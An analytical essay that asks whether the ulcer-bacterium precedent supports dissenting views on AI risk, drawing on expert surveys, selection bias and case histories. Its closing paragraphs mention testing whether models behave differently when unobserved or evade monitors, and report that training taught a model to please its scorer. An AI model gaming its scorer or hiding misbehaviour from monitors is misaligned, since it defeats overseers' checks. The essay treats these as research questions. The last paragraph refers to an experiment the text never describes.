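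In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offers a more careful way to use such cases. He separates views that experts have examined and rejected from views they have ignored. Biologists know the arguments for creationism and have written books against them. Experts react to other unorthodox ideas with something closer to boredom, because investigating them is nobody's job.

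His example of an ignored view is AI risk. When he became interested in it around 2007, people told him that no serious AI expert was worried. He found that this was mostly true, but also that "no legitimate AI experts were specifically not worried either". They worked on other things. A field's silence is weak evidence against an idea if its members would have been silent whether or not the idea was true.

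Scientists' silence about an idea isn't evidence for it either. Alexander admits that they also ignore complete cranks, who are too obscure to be worth refuting. The distinction only removes one reason for dismissing a view, and someone still has to make the case for it.

If Radomski and colleagues are right, the bacterial theory of ulcers was mostly an ignored view by the 1940s. By 1983 it fell between Alexander's two types, because several specialists had rejected it without examining it. Worry about AI got some of the same treatment. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) because some people were concerned about superintelligent machines while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

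Experts are also harder to identify in the case of AI. *Is my view contrarian?* points out that AI researchers know a lot about current methods but have usually not thought much about long-term effects. Those who have thought about them have no standard qualification and no special record of accurate forecasts, and may have chosen the subject because they were already worried. The ulcer case had a milder version of this problem, since gastroenterologists knew the disease and microbiologists knew the bacteria.

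### Whether worry about AI is still a minority view

By 2023 many AI experts had made their opinions on the risk known. In May that year many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In a large survey that year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, from 1,321 responses. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

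*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the survey's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So in 2023 many researchers saw a real risk, though few expected catastrophe.

Concern seems to have grown since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. The result is striking, but it measures something different. A researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, or because they consider even a 2% chance of extinction far too high.

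The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the 2023 question beforehand, and the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Most of that gap is probably due to the kind of person who attends such an event.

Several prominent researchers have recently given their own high estimates of the risk from AI. A senior researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, sees a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful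 risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

None of these three statements is a claim that catastrophe is likely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, but he remains far outside the mainstream.

Well-known researchers also take the other side. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists an estimate below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. It also describes two camps among experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. After the 2023 statement, Lajoie and Sridhar objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*.

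*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This could mean that the doubters, like the gastroenterologists of 1983, haven't examined the arguments. But people who already find the arguments convincing are more likely to study them, so the pattern would probably appear even if the arguments were bad.

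"Worry about AI" covers both common and unusual views. The belief that AI carries some risk of catastrophe is now common among researchers, so its defenders have little need to cite cases like Marshall and Warren's. Near-certainty of catastrophe is still a minority view. LeCun's near-certainty that catastrophe won't happen is probably one too, since the median researcher in 2023 put the chance about 500 times higher than he does.

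People who doubt the risk can therefore now cite the ulcer precedent in support of their own view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write as a group under attack from critics who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, "will destroy the world". They could easily compare themselves to Marshall, facing a crowd that has already made up its mind. Yet *disciplined iconoclasm*, posted the same month, treats the people worried about AI as the contrarians. In the discussion below the post, its author says that most AI experts doubt that language models will scale up to human-level general intelligence, and that the people who worry rarely engage with the reasons.

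## The selection-bias objection and the replies to it

Citing Marshall as a precedent invites the objection of selection bias, the error of reasoning from examples that reached us because of how they turned out. If the bacterium had turned out to be harmless, few people would have heard of the Australian doctor who drank a culture of it, and nobody would cite him in an argument about AI. His case shows that a dissenter can be right against most specialists, but not how often dissenters are right, because most of those who were wrong have been forgotten. Even Quartz, introducing a list of 20 ideas that scientists rejected and later accepted, warns that rejected ideas are far more often wrong.

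Ulcer research has its own forgotten cases. Rosenow blamed streptococci for ulcers, and a researcher named Turck blamed *Bacillus coli* early in the twentieth century. Others could not reproduce Turck's findings, according to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures illustrates the objection. Suppose 1,000 claims contradict an expert consensus and 20 of them are true, a base rate of 2%. Suppose also that other researchers can repeat the results behind 60% of the true claims and, through luck or a shared mistake, 3% of the false ones. Then 12 true claims and about 29 false ones have repeatable results, so a claim with a repeatable result has about a 29% chance of being true.

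The table adds two more invented assumptions, that experts ridicule 90% of dissenting claims, whether true or false, and that popular books retell half of the true claims but only one in 200 of the false ones.

| Claims (invented figures) | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dissenting claims | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Others can repeat the result | 12 | 29 | 29% |
| No repeatable result | 8 | 951 | 0.8% |
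| Experts ridicule the claim | 18 | 882 | 2% |
| Popular books retell the story | 10 | 5 | 67% |

Someone who learned about dissenters from those books would think two in three were right, when the true figure is one in fifty.

A repeatable result is twenty times as common among the true claims as among the false ones, so it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by twenty, from 20:980 to 400:980. Ridicule doesn't change the odds, because experts in this example laugh at true and false claims equally often. If real experts laugh more often at false claims, as one would hope, then ridicule counts slightly against a claim. *The Galileo Gambit* (Respectful Insolence, 2017) describes how promoters of alternative medicine, intelligent design and Holocaust denial compare themselves to Galileo and other scientists whom the orthodoxy of their time rejected. Anyone can make that comparison, so it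 gives an outsider almost no evidence about whether a claim is true.

A repeatable result also supports only the claim it tests. Other laboratories soon confirmed that Marshall's bacterium was present in the stomach, but it took the eradication trials to confirm that it caused ulcers.

The 29% figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of dissenting claims that are true. If that share were 10%, a claim that passed the same test would have a 69% chance of being true. If it were 0.2%, the chance would be about 4%.

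### Two attempts to count

Scott Alexander made a rough attempt to count scientific failures in *How Common Are Science Failures*, on Slate Star Codex. He wanted to know how seriously someone outside climate science should take the possibility that the whole field was wrong. He counted a failure only if it happened after 1900 and concerned a fundamental theory of an entire field. He also required that scientists had stubbornly resisted a well-known correct answer, that a large group of people, mostly outsiders, had been urging it on them for roughly the right reasons, and that everyone now agrees the establishment was wrong.

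He could think of three cases: Lysenkoism (the Soviet state's replacement for genetics), Freudian psychoanalysis, and behaviourism, which in its strong form denied that thoughts and emotions exist. He then guessed that about fifty fields of similar importance each had room for about five such theories over the past century. Three failures out of 250 theories is 1.2%. Adding three current theories that he strongly suspected but would not name raised the estimate to 2.4%, and allowing for having spotted only half of the undetected failures raised it to 3.6%.

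The figure of 250 theories is a guess, and the failure rate depends on it. The same three failures would give a rate of 7.5% with twenty fields and two theories each, or 0.3% with a hundred fields and ten theories each. The count of three failures is also doubtful. One commenter noted that two of them came from a field that Alexander, a psychiatrist, knew especially well, while the third was extremely well publicised. He might have found others if he had known as much about geology.

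The ulcer case would probably not count toward Alexander's percentage. The acid theory was important, but it was not the foundation of a whole field. The bacterial theory came from two hospital doctors, not a large group of outsiders whom the profession refused to hear, and doctors accepted it about as fast as the trials came in. Alexander meant to exclude cases like this, in which scientists were merely slow to find the right answer, so his percentage is of little use for judging the kind of error that people who cite Marshall have in mind.

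His figure also measures how often a consensus is wrong rather than how often a dissenter is right, and nearly all the critics of a wrong consensus can be wrong too. In the early twentieth century, rival theories blamed ulcers on gut bacteria, streptococci from bad teeth and a subconscious wish to be fed. But his criteria leave out dissenters who won quickly, as Marshall did, so correct dissent could be more common than his count suggests.

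Alexander added in the comments that it seems much rarer for all the experts to be wrong and amateurs right than for one of two camps of experts to be wrong. Experts now disagree about AI risk, so his 1 to 4% is a poor starting point for judging either side.

In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Alexander checked the first ten entries on a viral list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly ridiculed them before admitting they were right. Two fitted well. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about plasma in space for about thirty years, and geologists scorned Bretz for decades for saying an enormous flood had shaped part of Washington state. Alexander gave half a point each to Chandrasekhar, for black holes, and Chladni, for meteorites, and concluded that about a third of the ten fitted the story.

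Most of the others on the list had an easier time. According to the list, physicists bitterly opposed Doppler for two decades, but someone successfully tested his effect within three years. Arrhenius's examiners were unimpressed by his thesis, but the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald travelled to Sweden to try to recruit him. Bill Beatty, who compiled the list, wrote a reply, and Alexander linked to it from his post along with his own answer. Beatty had noted on the list that Crick and Watson were "not ridiculed", and that the story he had attached to the inventors of the transistor was about another Bell Labs project.

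Everyone on Beatty's list turned out to be right, so the audit can't supply a base rate either. It tests whether correct dissenters usually endure long ridicule, and most of these ten did not. The sample is small and the half points are one blogger's judgement, but the result is another reason not to treat ridicule as a sign of truth.

Alexander guessed that recognition took about ten years on average, and he thought AI risk had followed the same pattern. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began writing about it extensively in the early 2000s, and within about ten years it had become a mostly accepted part of the field. Alexander took this as a sign that science deals well with strange ideas. But researchers had accepted only that the risk was worth studying, and Alexander himself says nobody would claim a consensus in favour of Bostrom's theories. The ulcer specialists spent much of their decade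 on trials that could have proved Marshall wrong. For AI, the signs of acceptance Alexander lists are a conference, an ethics board, new research groups, famous supporters and surveys of opinion, none of which could have shown that the worry was mistaken.

He also admits that his defence of consensus is hard to refute, because he can credit the process when scientists correct a mistake and call the critic a crackpot when they see no mistake.

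### The correct dissenter nobody counted

Selection can also hide people who were right. John Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, patented his pill, Elgaco, in November 1961, according to *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié*. It contained streptomycin, two quinolines (also antibacterial drugs) and vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results.

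According to Atwood's post for Science-Based Medicine, the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected Lykoudis's paper in 1966. The following year he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in a state hospital, with 50 ulcer patients on Elgaco and 50 on conventional treatment. He wrote that he could understand the authorities refusing to approve his drug, but not refusing to test it. The authorities refused again, and in November 1968 a disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980.

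In the Lancet paper *John Lykoudis*, Rigas, Feretis and Papavassiliou (1999) call Lykoudis an "unappreciated discoverer". They could do this only because Marshall and Warren had by then proved the same idea. A doctor who is right about a disease whose cause is still unknown looks like a crank. No count of vindicated dissenters will include him, and nobody knows how many such doctors there are.

It would have been hard to recognise at the time that Lykoudis was right. He kept notes on thousands of patients but did not record how each one fared. He never saw or cultured the bacterium, and when regulators pressed him to name it, he proposed several known microbes in turn without making a strong case for any. The surgeon David Gorski, also writing for Science-Based Medicine, adds that a response to antibiotics would not have proved him right, because some of them do more than kill bacteria. Erythromycin,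 for example, makes the gut move faster. In the worked example, Lykoudis is one of the eight people with a true claim and no repeatable result. An official could not tell these eight from the 951 people with false claims, and would be wrong only eight times if he turned away all 959.

The refusal to run the trial is harder to defend. The authorities rejected Elgaco because it lacked controlled trials, and then declined to hold one. Drug companies had little reason to pay for one, since the ingredients had been on the market for years and a patent would have been hard to protect. Gorski describes a trial that doctors could have run in the 1960s, using X-rays before and after treatment to check whether the ulcers had healed. A ministry can't test every remedy whose inventor asks for a trial, and Atwood points out that Nicholas Gonzalez, a physician whose methods he rejects, also spent years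 asking for one. But Lykoudis's test needed only 100 patients, and ulcers were common.

### Three replies

People who cite Marshall can accept the selection-bias objection and still reply that a single case refutes the idea that experts are never wrong. That is true, but hardly anyone holds that idea. The reply is useful only against someone who rejects a view because experts reject it and won't look any further.

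Defenders of the precedent can also reply that some dissenters have better evidence than others, and that an outsider can often see this before anyone knows who is right. Marshall and Lykoudis were both right and both met disbelief, but Marshall could give other laboratories something to look for. This is a good reply, though it is easy to misuse. Marshall was also young, stubborn and new to the field, as are many dissenters who are wrong. Picking out the features of a famous winner repeats the selection bias unless we also check how often people who were wrong had the same features. Rosenow had laboratory findings and a specific microbe, and he was influential for a time, but he lacked a result that held up when others used his technique. This suggests that repeatability is worth more than laboratory evidence alone. Nobody has measured how much more, and the 60% and 3% in the worked example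 are made up.

The most important reply for AI is that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions. If *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss and *r* the share of the risk that a precaution removes, the precaution is worth taking on average when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than its cost. For example, if there is a 2% chance of losing a million lives, a precaution that removes a quarter of that risk saves 5,000 lives on average, compared with five if the chance is 0.002%.

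This argument can hold even if the dissenter is probably wrong, but it still needs a value for *p*, and the ulcer story can't provide one. The researchers' median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey is a much better starting point. Human extinction is also so large a loss that the calculation can favour a precaution even when *p* is tiny, so anyone could justify almost any precaution by describing a bad enough disaster. The precaution also has to work, and a country that slowed its own AI development while others carried on might remove very little of the risk.

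Precautions can do harm as well. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't real. They judged only four to be false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, a blight of American corn, and the swine flu that the United States prepared for in 1976. The costs of these four were mainly economic, but the swine flu measures led to some deaths. In about a third of the 88 cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions.

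Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases depends heavily on their definition. A case counted only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger had not been real. The Scientific Alliance, in a comment published by Cambridge Network, objected that this leaves out the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, although children caught dangerous diseases because their parents had been frightened off it. The objection is fair. Hansen and Tickner put that scare among alarms on which regulators never acted, which makes sense in a study of regulation, but a count of the harm done by false alarms should include it. The 88 cases also came from people looking for examples of overreaction, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false.

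### The record of failed alarms

People who doubt the risk from AI have a rival reference class, which is warnings about technology that did not come true. Some of the best examples come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to popularise the fear that AI will kill everyone and now considers that outcome almost certain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that in 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

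This is a good reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, which the same essay says deserves extremely serious attention. The essay also calls its examples "cherry-picked" and says a fuller survey of his predictions would make his record look better.

The wider list of failed alarms has the same problem as the list of vindicated dissenters, because people compiled both knowing how each case turned out. Someone else could list correct warnings, such as those about asbestos and damage to the ozone layer. Some alarms may also look false because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided there had never been much of a problem.

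A list of past warnings of human extinction would contain only warnings that did not come true, whether the danger had been small or large, because nobody would be left to look back on one that did.

### What a test could settle

Ulcer specialists could soon test Marshall's claim directly instead of relying on reference classes. Any hospital that took stomach biopsies could look for the bacterium, and Marshall's main trial needed only 100 patients and about three years. If he had been wrong, the patients would have taken ineffective pills for a few weeks.

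Nobody can test whether AI will cause a catastrophe by letting one happen, because there would be no comparison group and perhaps no second attempt. Another year without a disaster also does little to disprove the claim, because people who worry about AI mostly fear systems more capable than today's.

Researchers can, however, test some steps in the argument. They can check whether training gives a system aims its developers did not intend, whether the system behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, and whether monitors catch it when it misbehaves. Each test could produce evidence that the people who worry are wrong.

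That is evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to please whatever scores it, and the experiment could have come out the other way. Pleasing a scorer is still far from seeking power or escaping control. The run also left out safety training, so a sceptic can accept the result and still expect developers to train the habit away before release. Researchers could test that expectation by repeating the experiment with safety training included.
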